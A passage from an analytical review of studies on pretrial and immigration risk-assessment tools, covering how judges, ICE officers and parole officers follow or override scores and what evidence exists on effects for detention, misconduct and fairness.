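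### Two explanations for the lack of effect

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, both of them best guesses. One is that the PSA distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The results for new offences were similar.

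Those figures probably make the PSA look weaker than it was. They exclude defendants who were never released, and commissioners may have used information not reflected in the score to keep the most dangerous high scorers in jail. They also count a high scorer who was released for only a week the same as a low scorer who was free for a year, although the high scorer had much less time to miss a hearing or commit a crime. Supervision could flatten the pattern further if commissioners ordered more of it for high scorers and it worked. The flat pattern is therefore not strong evidence that the PSA ranked people less well in Dane County than elsewhere, although it may have.

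The other explanation is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% would offend or miss court if they had a signature bond but not if they had, for example, low cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

If that is right, the PSA could have prevented very little misconduct. Among 100 defendants who scored 5, it moved about 13 from signature bonds to cash bail. If cash bail would prevent misconduct by 5% of those 13, that is 0.65 people, even in a group whose bail decisions the PSA changed noticeably. Any reduction among all defendants would be smaller still, since commissioners also became more lenient towards people with low scores.

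The 5% figure is less certain than the comparison between the two groups, because the trial randomized the PSA but not bail. To estimate how bail affects behaviour, researchers have to compare people who look alike in the data but received different bail decisions. Imai and colleagues use a method of this kind. They note that commissioners had information the researchers lacked, and they test how much it could change their results. If commissioners set bail for people they correctly judged to be more dangerous than their records suggested, the comparison would underestimate how much crime bail prevents, and the true share might be more than 5%.

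The estimate is still plausible given the interim data. About 29% of people with signature bonds had new criminal activity, as did 30% of those with small cash bail. The rate was 14% among people with larger cash bail, presumably in part because more of them stayed in jail. These groups differ in other ways, so the figures don't measure the effect of bail, but they show that people with small cash bail were often free to offend. The small rise in missed court dates that Albright found after Kentucky began automatic releases is also consistent with the estimate.

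A low response to bail also means that an accurate decision to set cash bail often prevents no offence. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into three types: safe people, who would not offend on either a signature bond or cash bail; preventable cases, who would offend only on a signature bond; and risky people, who would offend on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 defendants include 72 safe people, 5 preventable cases and 23 risky people. Under the usual measure of accuracy, cash bail is correct for all 28 who would offend on a signature bond, but it would stop only 5 of them from offending.

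The PSA estimates how likely people are to offend, which may be a poor guide to whether bail would stop them. A man with a long record might commit another theft even with $300 at stake, while the same sum might make someone with a shorter record more careful. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their measure considers only what people would do on a signature bond, and explain that also considering what they would do under cash bail requires stronger assumptions. Their accuracy results are therefore about prediction and don't show how much good or harm the decisions did.

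Neither of Danser and colleagues' explanations accounts for the unchanged number of days in jail. Moving people between signature bonds and cash bail should change how long they spend in jail, even if the score is useless and bail deters nobody. Jail time probably didn't change because the changes in decisions were small and partly cancelled each other out. Most of the extra cash bail for defendants who scored 5 was for $500 or less, which some of them could probably pay straight away. Small and offsetting changes in decisions would also be enough to hide most effects on crime, so the trial can't show which of the two explanations is right.

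Trials in other places could help show whether the same explanations hold there. Danser and colleagues planned to check this and report the combined results to Dane County, but they don't seem to have published those results yet. Similar trials have taken place in Polk and Linn Counties in Iowa and in four counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) describes the Utah trial, which assigned each defendant to the same group for all arrests.

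Utah's judges made their first bail decision from an electronic file, without a hearing. They had the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half of the trial, the PSA. Because researchers could see everything the judges saw, they could much more safely compare similar defendants who received different decisions, and so estimate how many people respond to bail. But the lack of a hearing makes the trial less informative about places like Dane County, where a commissioner can learn things from the defendant or the lawyers that never enter the file.

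## One large city: whether judges' overrides beat the algorithm

The Dane County trial could only put limits on how accurate the score alone would have been, because nobody saw how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Angelova and colleagues (Review of Economic Studies, 2025) dealt with the same missing outcomes in another court by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. They tested whether judges who see a score and can override it make better decisions than they would by always following it.

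### The city and its tool

The data come from a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Its pretrial agency began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s and has since updated the tool several times to fit local defendants. The data cover 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges from October 2016, when the city adopted a new version of the tool, to March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews the tool relied on.

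The tool adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions, pending charges and whether the defendant is already on probation or parole. It then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6. For everyone else it recommends release, either without conditions (25% of cases) or with regular check-ins by phone (11%) or in person (48%). It never recommends money bail.

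The judge sees the scores in a report that also gives the defendant's race, gender, address and telephone number, and describes the charges in detail. A pretrial officer can add aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, and can recommend overriding the tool. Officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

Judges usually make up their minds from this report before the hearing starts. The defendant appears by video from the jail, the hearing lasts less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attends. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges had read, which is rare in studies of real courts.

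### Overrides in both directions

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Misconduct in this table means missing court or being arrested again before the case ended.

| Recommendation and result | Cases | Average prior arrests | On probation or parole | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, and released | 28,208 | 7.0 | 18% | 14% |
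| Release, but detained | 3,784 | 12.9 | 52% | unknown |
| Detention, but released | 3,142 | 17.9 | 46% | 29% |
| Detention, and detained | 2,721 | 19.9 | 65% | unknown |

Overrides toward release and toward detention nearly cancelled out. The tool recommended release for 84.5% of defendants, and 82.8% were released. Judges here disagreed with the tool mostly about which people to release, whereas in Kentucky and Dane County they differed from the recommendations a good deal in severity. The tool still influenced judges, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

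Some of these overrides may not have been what the judge intended. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he got out, even by paying money bail, and as detained if he couldn't pay. Of the people released against the tool's advice, 82% had paid bail. A judge who set a high amount to keep a defendant in jail therefore appears in the table as lenient if the defendant's family paid the deposit, which is typically 10% of the bail. They treat a high amount as a decision to detain and a low one as a decision to release, but the report judges receive doesn't include what a defendant can afford.

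### Estimating what detained people would have done

The method relies on lenient and strict judges seeing similar defendants. This should hold among people arrested at similar times, because the court runs day and night with judges taking shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on when police arrest him. The researchers checked this and found that facts such as age, record and charge did not predict how lenient a defendant's judge was.

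The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. Because no judge released everyone, the researchers had to estimate how often defendants would commit misconduct if the court released them all. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew the best-fitting straight line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%.

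They then repeated the exercise with only the defendants whom the tool rated below a given number of points. Many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line has less far to run. Each cut-off gives the misconduct rate that the court would see if it released exactly the people below it. These are some of the estimates:

| Share of defendants released in order of score | Estimated misconduct among them |
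|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the tool's actual recommendation) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

The last step compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If judge $j$ releases a share $R_j$ of defendants and a share $M_j$ of those commit misconduct, her gap is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_A(R_j),$$

where $M_A(R_j)$ is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate when it releases the same share. A positive gap means that she chose worse than the score alone.

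Suppose two judges both see misconduct among 15% of the people they release, but one releases 80% of defendants and the other 92%. Releasing the same shares by the algorithm's ranking would give misconduct rates of about 13.0% and 14.2%, so the stricter judge's gap from the algorithm is 2.0 points and the lenient judge's is 0.8. The stricter judge jails 12 more people in every 100 without lowering the misconduct rate among those released. A judge who overrides the tool only because she wants a different release rate has a gap of zero.

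### What the method has to assume

If strict judges tended to get more dangerous defendants, their defendants' misconduct rates would make these judges look less skilled than they were. Cases are assigned as if at random, which rules this out, but only within similar shifts. The researchers adjust for the shift, assuming that a judge who is lenient by day is also lenient by night.

The straight line is a bigger assumption, because it rules out the possibility that the people whom even the most lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than the trend suggests. The researchers tested this by extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assuming that all or none of the remaining people would commit misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 87% and 90%. Unlike some older methods, this one doesn't assume that a lenient judge would release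 everyone a strict one would, which would amount to assuming that all judges are equally good at predicting.

The third assumption is that judges release the defendants they consider least risky first. Judges in Virginia could lawfully be lenient to a defendant because he was young, but the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether other aims could explain their results. Most judges did worse than the algorithm on new arrests alone, on violent arrests alone, and on offences weighted by their estimated cost to society. At least 74% did worse in every subgroup examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, so favouring any one of those groups can't explain the result. The study didn't test whether judges kept parents out of jail for their children's sake, so a judge who did this would still count as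 unskilled.

### How far the judges fell short

Misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher, on average, than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number (standard error 0.5). Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random selection. A more complex algorithm they built from the same facts reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so the city would reduce misconduct far more by following its simple tool than by improving it.

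A rough check on the comparison with the algorithm needs no straight lines. Judges and the tool would release nearly the same share of people, so the question is mainly how the 3,784 low-risk people whom judges detained would have behaved. About 15.9% of the people judges released committed misconduct. For the tool's recommendations to do equally badly, the misconduct rate among those 3,784 would have to be about

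$$\frac{0.159 \times 31{,}992 - 0.14 \times 28{,}208}{3{,}784} \approx 30\%.$$

That is twice the rate among the low-risk people whom judges released, and about the same as the rate among released people with the highest score. The rate could be that high only if judges were very good at spotting danger that the tool missed. The study's estimates imply a rate of about 12%, which may be too low because these people had longer records than the low-risk people who were released. If the true rate were 20%, the judges' shortfall would be about half as large, but they would still do worse than the tool.

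The claim that most judges do worse than a lottery is much less secure. It rests on comparing the 15.9% misconduct rate among people the judges released with an estimated 14.7% if everyone were released. Of every 100 defendants, judges released about 83, and about 13.2 of those committed misconduct. If releasing all 100 would raise that number to only 14.7, the 17 people detained would have added just 1.5, a rate of about 9%. That would mean judges detained unusually safe people, which seems unlikely because the tool had recommended detention for 42% of those detained and only 10% of those released.

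Noise can't produce this result either, because a judge who decided at random would match the lottery on average. To do worse, she would have to rely on misleading facts. A simpler explanation is that the line ends too low, underestimating the misconduct rate for all defendants. The margin of error allows a rate of up to about 16.7%, at which the average judge would do slightly better than a lottery.

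The study's alternative estimates also suggest that the two claims deserve different degrees of confidence:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
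| Defendants charged with felonies only | 78% | 14% |

Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than it does now. This claim depends on the same doubtful estimate. Even if the estimate is right, the number of people committing misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 in every 100 defendants, because many more people would be free.

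The study also has no group of judges who decided without the score. It compares judges who saw the score with the score alone, so it can't show whether seeing the score made the city's judges decide better or worse.

### The judges who did better

An estimated 10% of judges do better than the algorithm. That is about six of the court's 62 judges, and the researchers can't identify which six. The average judge in the data released about 500 people, few enough for luck to move her misconduct rate by about 3 points either way, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. In the raw figures, 24% of judges appeared to beat the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues estimate that more than half of that share was luck. The margin of error on the remaining 10% runs from zero to about 22%, so some judges probably, though not certainly, do beat the algorithm.

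To look for differences between judges, the researchers labeled 43 of them low-skill because each was at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and labeled the other 19 high-skill. The high-skill group is three times as large as the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm in the headline result, so it probably includes many who were slightly worse than the algorithm. At equal release rates, misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the high-skill judges than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the low-skill judges. These gaps are partly circular because the researchers used the same outcomes to sort the judges and to compare them.

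As a better test of skill, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and checked whether differences between judges persisted. If one judge's estimated gap was one point larger than another's in the earlier half, it was on average 0.69 points larger in the later half (standard error 0.27). Luck would not carry over like this, so at least some of the difference between judges is real.

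The same study reports that the better judges were also fairer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. The researchers compared how often white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct were released, and about a third of judges had a smaller disparity than the algorithm. Judges with smaller disparities were more likely to be in the high-skill group. But when the researchers measured accuracy by each judge's gap instead of the two skill groups, they found no relationship between accuracy and disparity. There is also no sign that judges have to trade accuracy against fairness.

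### What separates the two groups

High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as low-skill judges, and the two groups' release rates were nearly the same at every score. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their gaps were 2.5 points larger on average. With eight characteristics tested on 62 judges, one such result might be due to chance, although the 2.5-point difference is large compared with its standard error of 0.7. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* reports that New York City judges with law enforcement backgrounds detain more people and set higher bail, but this measures their severity, not how well they choose whom to detain.

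The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts that the tool also uses, and estimated how much misconduct would have followed if judges had always done what the model predicted. Both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm, by 0.2 points for high-skill judges and 0.7 for low-skill judges. In their actual decisions, high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than they would have by following the model's predictions, and low-skill judges did about 2.8 points worse. Nearly all of the difference between the groups therefore comes from decisions that can't be predicted from the tool's facts, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that private information is the likely cause.

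Some of that information is in the reports. The table shows how each fact changed the chance of release among defendants with similar scores and records.

| Fact in the report | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| No telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
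| Any aggravating factor | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

According to the researchers, the low-skill judges gave too much weight to the address and the telephone, which predict little about risk, and too little to aggravating factors and violent charges, which predict more. All the differences between the two groups of judges except the one for telephones are statistically significant, but they matter for very few defendants. Only 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address, so the groups' different treatment of it changed the result for about 1 defendant in 600. All the private information that the researchers coded from the reports accounted for only about 0.3 points of the 5-point difference between the groups.

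This is puzzling because judges decided mostly from these reports. The useful information may lie in details that the researchers didn't code, such as the exact circumstances of a charge. Part of the difference may also come from the conditions judges set for the people they released. High-skill judges were 10 points less likely to set money bail. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim. If those conditions prevent some misconduct, high-skill judges may get better results without being better at predicting it, and comparing misconduct rates can't show whether they are.

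Money bail could also make a judge look unskilled even if her predictions are accurate. If she sets the same amount for two men of equal risk, the one with savings goes home and the other stays in jail. The more she relies on money bail, the more release depends on wealth, which the tool does not use.

Judges also differed in how they reacted when someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. After a judge heard such a case, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over her next four shifts. A figure in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that low-skill judges were strictest in the second shift, when their release rate was about 12 points below normal. High-skill judges showed no such fall, although the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Release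 rates dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. One person's crime is almost no help in predicting what an unrelated defendant will do, and the judge who heard the case had usually not been the one who released the person arrested.

Angelova and colleagues also asked judges how much weight they give to various facts when they set money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. Only 28 judges answered, at least a year after the last case in the data, so these results are tentative.

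### Judges facing an election

If recommendations work by protecting judges from blame, as Albright suggests for Kentucky, they should have more influence shortly before an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this using partisan elections in 2017, comparing 17 judges up for re-election with 38 who were not. Their 38,953 cases come from a period that overlaps with that of the larger study.

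Judges facing an election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. This fits the idea that judges fear blame, but it doesn't show that they wanted the recommendation as cover, because detaining people who look dangerous is the safe choice before an election even if no tool recommends it. It would have been stronger evidence if judges had also followed more recommendations to release, since those go against the safe choice.

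Misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. But the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The tool recommended detention in 20% of these cases. If judges detained an extra 10% of that group, and 29% of those extra detainees would otherwise have committed misconduct, the court would prevent about 0.6 cases per 100 defendants. The 17 judges heard only 9,513 cases in nearly three years, so a change of that size over a few months would be hard to detect. The result shows that pressure can bring judges closer to a recommendation without any visible gain in safety.

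### Limiting overrides, or choosing who may make them

In the main study, Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year at the judges' existing release rates, which is an argument for limiting overrides. The effects would depend on which overrides were banned. Banning judges from releasing people against the tool's advice would have kept 3,142 more people in jail over the study period, of whom about 900 went on to commit misconduct and about 2,200 did not. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release someone who commits misconduct than to detain someone who wouldn't. The study doesn't settle this because it holds release rates fixed. Banning judges from detaining people whom the tool would release would have freed 3,784 people but led to some additional misconduct.

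Either ban would also bind the judges who do better than the algorithm. A court could let only those judges override, but it would first have to identify them. The average judge in the study decided about 180 cases a year. At that pace, a judge whose misconduct rate was truly 1.5 points below the algorithm's would need about 15 years of cases before the difference became statistically significant. A judge whose rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's would need about three years. Restricting overrides by judges with poor records is therefore more practical than reserving overrides for the best judges, though it would still sometimes penalise judges who were only unlucky.

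Selecting judges by background is quicker but cruder. The only characteristic that predicted skill was having worked in the police, and a court that used it to select judges would turn away some good ones based on a result that nobody has yet repeated elsewhere.

Training might help if low-skill judges make mistakes because they rely on addresses, race and recent bad news. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to disregard race, to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail, and to learn from regular feedback about released people who went on to commit misconduct. That feedback would need to be designed carefully, because laypeople in Green and Chen's second set of experiments predicted worse when they saw individual outcomes alongside the score, and a judge who hears only about failures may become stricter without getting better at choosing whom to release.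 A summary of how often people with a given fact in their file commit misconduct would avoid both problems.

The researchers also propose giving the tool the facts that good judges use. Aggravating factors would be easy to add, since officers already record them. But the private information coded so far explains so little of the difference between judges that adding it would probably improve the tool only slightly.

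## Texas, immigration detention, parole and the pooled evidence

Angelova and colleagues couldn't compare judges who saw a score with judges who didn't. Travis County, Texas, allows that comparison because it introduced a score abruptly. Before 14 January 2013, most defendants there had no research-based score. From that day, officials scored about 80% of the people who arrived at the jail.

### A two-month change in Travis County

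Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants who arrived shortly before the change with those who arrived shortly after it. The county had not announced the exact date, so hardly anyone could have timed a crime around it, and the two groups should otherwise be alike.

The county used a tool from Ohio that adds up points for age, past failures to appear, past jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. A pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates the score and places him in a low, moderate or high category. Officers often also recommend release or detention, and they pass recommendations for release on to the judge. The judge can release the defendant without payment, require payment or refuse bail.

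Release without payment rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, both in relative terms. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), a working paper version with the same title, reports that 63% of defendants between 2011 and 2015 were released without payment and 35% spent more than two days in jail before their case ended. The changes therefore come to about 4 and 3 percentage points respectively. To see how often chance would produce results this large, the researchers repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had changed. About 2% of those dates showed a bigger rise in release and about 4% a bigger fall in detention, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be dismissed.

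Poor defendants seem to have gained most. In the working paper's preferred analysis, release without payment rose by 6.9 points among them and 2.0 points among everyone else. One would expect a difference, since people with savings could already pay and go home, but this one could be due to chance.

The working paper found no rise in arrests for violent crime before trial. It claims to rule out an increase of more than 2%, but that figure comes from a comparison over a wider range of dates than the preferred one. In the preferred comparison, the margin of error includes an increase of up to about 0.24 percentage points on a base of 1.5%, or roughly a sixth. Arrests for nonviolent crime rose by about 1 percentage point from a base of around 11%, which could also be due to chance.

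The study is good evidence that judges became more lenient, but it provides almost no evidence of how accurately they chose whom to release. If all the additional nonviolent arrests came from the 3 extra people in every 100 who avoided detention, about a third of those people would have been arrested again, which would suggest that judges had chosen badly. But the true rise in arrests may be zero, and some of the arrests may have come from people who would have got out anyway by paying.

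Neither change lasted more than two months. The effects of Kentucky's mandate also faded, but over a couple of years. Sloan and colleagues suggest that training around the launch made Travis County's judges pay attention to the scores for a while, or that the novelty wore off. A 4-point effect that lasts two months adds only about 0.7 points to the yearly average, so a researcher who compared all of 2012 with all of 2013 could easily have missed it.

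Risk assessment looks much better in a comparison between counties. *Liberty and Justice* (2021), a fact sheet from the Public Policy Research Institute at Texas A&M University, compares Travis County with Tarrant County, where nearly everyone released before trial has to pay. It concludes that risk assessment has significant benefits for Texas counties. But Travis County was one of the first in Texas to try to reduce pretrial detention, and its judges released most defendants without payment throughout this period. A brief 4-point change can't account for much of the difference between the two counties. Most of the difference probably comes from local policy and judges' habits, which also led Travis County to adopt a score.

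### When the immigration tool stopped recommending release

A change to a risk tool had a larger effect at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE officers decide whether to detain people during their deportation cases and, like bail judges, consider whether each person might flee or be dangerous.

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how immigration officers have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013. The tool combines database records with interview answers to rate each person's risk to public safety and risk of flight as low, medium or high, then recommends what to do. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

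Until 5 June 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend release, recommend detention or leave the choice to a supervisor. That day, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

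An agency spokesman quoted in a letter from ICE (2018) pointed out that officers still had the power to release people. They used it only slightly more often than before. If 5 in 100 people were released and the tool recommended detaining at least 90, officers and supervisors released at most about 6% of the people it recommended detaining. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain.

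The officers' deference to the tool was lopsided. Before the change, they had overridden well over half of its recommendations to release, so they clearly didn't trust it in general. Removing those recommendations still mattered, because an officer who wanted to release someone now had to disagree with the tool in writing and persuade a supervisor. Hausman found that supervisors also became more likely to overrule decisions to release.

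Officers also influenced the tool. ICE had revised an earlier version to bring it closer to supervisors' decisions. Koulish and Evans found that officers in the New York area began to disagree with the tool in February 2017, a month after President Trump took office and four months before ICE changed the software. *The Human Factor*, another study of the same tool, likewise reports that context affected both how staff used the algorithm and how the agency edited it. A gradual shift in attitudes helps to explain why officers didn't resist the change, though it can't explain a sudden drop in June.

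Hausman suggests that officers deferred because they lack independence. Bail judges, by contrast, have no supervisor who signs off on each release. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically, when the scores helped them manage competing pressures from surrounding institutions.

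However, working for an agency doesn't by itself make people defer. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, many of them officers who calculate scores for the courts. In Virginia, these officers can override the pretrial tool's recommendation by giving a written reason. Some also influence the score less openly, through the answers they record. For example, the tool counts a defendant as employed if he works 20 hours a week, and one officer said he didn't care whether the job was on the books. Riley notes that officers make these decisions far from public view. ICE's officers needed a supervisor's approval every time, which may matter more than whether the decision-maker is a judge.

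The law also explains part of the difference, because it required detention in 35% of the New York cases, almost regardless of risk. Paperwork probably explains less, since officers could evidently override the tool without justifying their decisions very well. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a later inspection, which found that ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. In a sample of those releases, 71% of the records lacked a sufficient justification.

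Hausman's immigration study provides no evidence that the tool improved anyone's predictions. ICE had decided to detain more people and used the software to carry out that decision. Albright found the opposite effect in Kentucky, where a recommendation to release made judges more lenient even though the points behind it had not changed. Unlike Albright's study, Hausman's can't isolate the effect of the recommendations, because ICE also changed the flight-risk scores.

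### Forecasts and overrides in parole

Many of the people parole officials deal with will be freed anyway, so the officials may instead have to decide when to release someone or how closely to supervise him afterwards.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in this field, by Pennsylvania's parole board, for which they cite Berk (2017). The board used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi present it as an example of the technique, not as evidence of how the board's decisions changed. Simulations have given conflicting results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and they suggest that the usual inputs, such as age and criminal history, may be too few and too simple for it to have much advantage.

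In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied overrides in Georgia, using data on people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. The agency's tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers can override the recommendation by choosing a different level.

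The researchers focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers followed the recommendation for about three quarters of them.

| | Followed the tool | Stricter than the tool | More lenient than the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,157 | 1,254 | 941 |
| Average age at release | 31.9 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Earlier felony arrests | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Earlier drug arrests | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
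| Earlier arrests for violence | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| New arrest within three years | 62% | 55% | 63% |

After various adjustments, people whom officers supervised more strictly than the tool recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested. People supervised less strictly than recommended were rearrested at about the same rate as those whose officers followed the tool. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that strict overrides reduce reoffending and that lenient ones save resources without increasing it.

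They also argue that the benefit of strict overrides is probably larger than it looks, because officers choose people they consider dangerous. The table makes this doubtful, since the people officers were stricter with had more arrests for violence but were also older and had fewer arrests overall. A man with one serious assault on his record may worry an officer more than a man with many theft and drug charges, yet be less likely to be arrested again for any offense. If so, part of the 5 to 8 point difference existed before supervision began.

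According to the paper, Georgia assigned parolees to officers at random, but this doesn't remove selection bias, because each officer still chose which of her own parolees to treat more strictly, and the main analysis compares those she chose with those she didn't. A more convincing analysis would compare everyone assigned to officers who often override with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do, much as Angelova and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges. Strict supervision could also reduce arrests by uncovering parole violations that send people back to prison, where they are less likely to be arrested again.

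The result for lenient overrides is a little more reassuring. Officers were lenient with people who had longer records, which should have made leniency look harmful, yet the new arrest rate was about the same. But officers may have known that these people were doing well in ways the records don't show.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that officers predict better than the score. Stricter supervision might have helped other people with the same scores just as much, so the officers' choices, like judges' overrides, need to be compared with random ones.

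### Why the pooled estimates look larger

In a systematic review, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when agencies used risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that they estimated an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell. Suppose 35% of defendants are detained, as in Travis County. The odds of detention are then 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Multiplying them by an odds ratio of 0.63 gives 0.34, which corresponds to a detention rate of about 25%. An odds ratio of 0.85 would mean a fall in reoffending from 30% to about 27%.

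A fall in detention from 35% to 25% would be large, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small. This fall is more than three times the brief change in Travis County and more than twice the initial change in Kentucky. The studies in Virginia and Dane County found no clear reduction.

Some of the 22 studies may cover places where tools really did have larger effects. But more than half of them had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A common weakness of research on reforms is that courts rarely introduce a score and change nothing else. They may also train staff, tell police to make fewer arrests or expand drug treatment. A simple before-and-after study measures

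$$\text{observed change} = \text{effect of the score} + \text{effect of other reforms} + \text{change that would have happened anyway}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county starts using a score and opens a treatment centre as an alternative to jail in the same month. Detention falls from 40% to 32%. In a similar county that opens a treatment centre but doesn't use a score, detention falls from 40% to 34%. The score therefore accounts for 2 of the 8 percentage points. A before-and-after study of the first county would report an odds ratio of 0.71, but the odds ratio for the score alone is about 0.91.

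The last term in the equation can also be misleading. Counties tend to look for reforms when their jails are unusually full, and an unusually full jail will often become less crowded without any reform. Pooling many such studies doesn't remove the error, because averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions. Reforms that accompany a score usually have the same aim as the score, so they bias most of the estimates in the same direction.

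Comparing people with and without scores in the same court can mislead. In Travis County, people who had violated parole and people whose lawyers persuaded officials not to assess them were less likely to get a score. Either group might have fared differently from other defendants even if the tool had no effect. Sloan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing everyone who arrived before the change with everyone who arrived after it, whether or not they had a score. Their method also removes the effect of slow trends, since little else changes from one day to the next, but not the effect of anything that started at the same time as the tool, such as the training.

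The evidence on race is more limited. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found little evidence that risk tools had different effects by race or ethnicity, but lamented the shortage of good studies. This does not establish that the tools have the same effects across groups. Sloan and colleagues' working paper gives separate results by income but not by race, and Hausman's data contained no demographic information. In Virginia and Dane County, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out moderate changes in disparity.

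Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They found studies through targeted searches, citations and their own knowledge of the field rather than an exhaustive search, and most of the research concerns a few tools in the United States. Still, their conclusion fits the better-designed studies of judges more closely than the pooled odds ratio for incarceration does.

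They also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, and the fading effects in Virginia and Travis County support this view. ICE officers hardly ever departed from a recommendation to detain, but they were not simply trusting the algorithm, since they had rejected most of its recommendations to release. ICE also wanted them to detain more people and had chosen what the algorithm would recommend.
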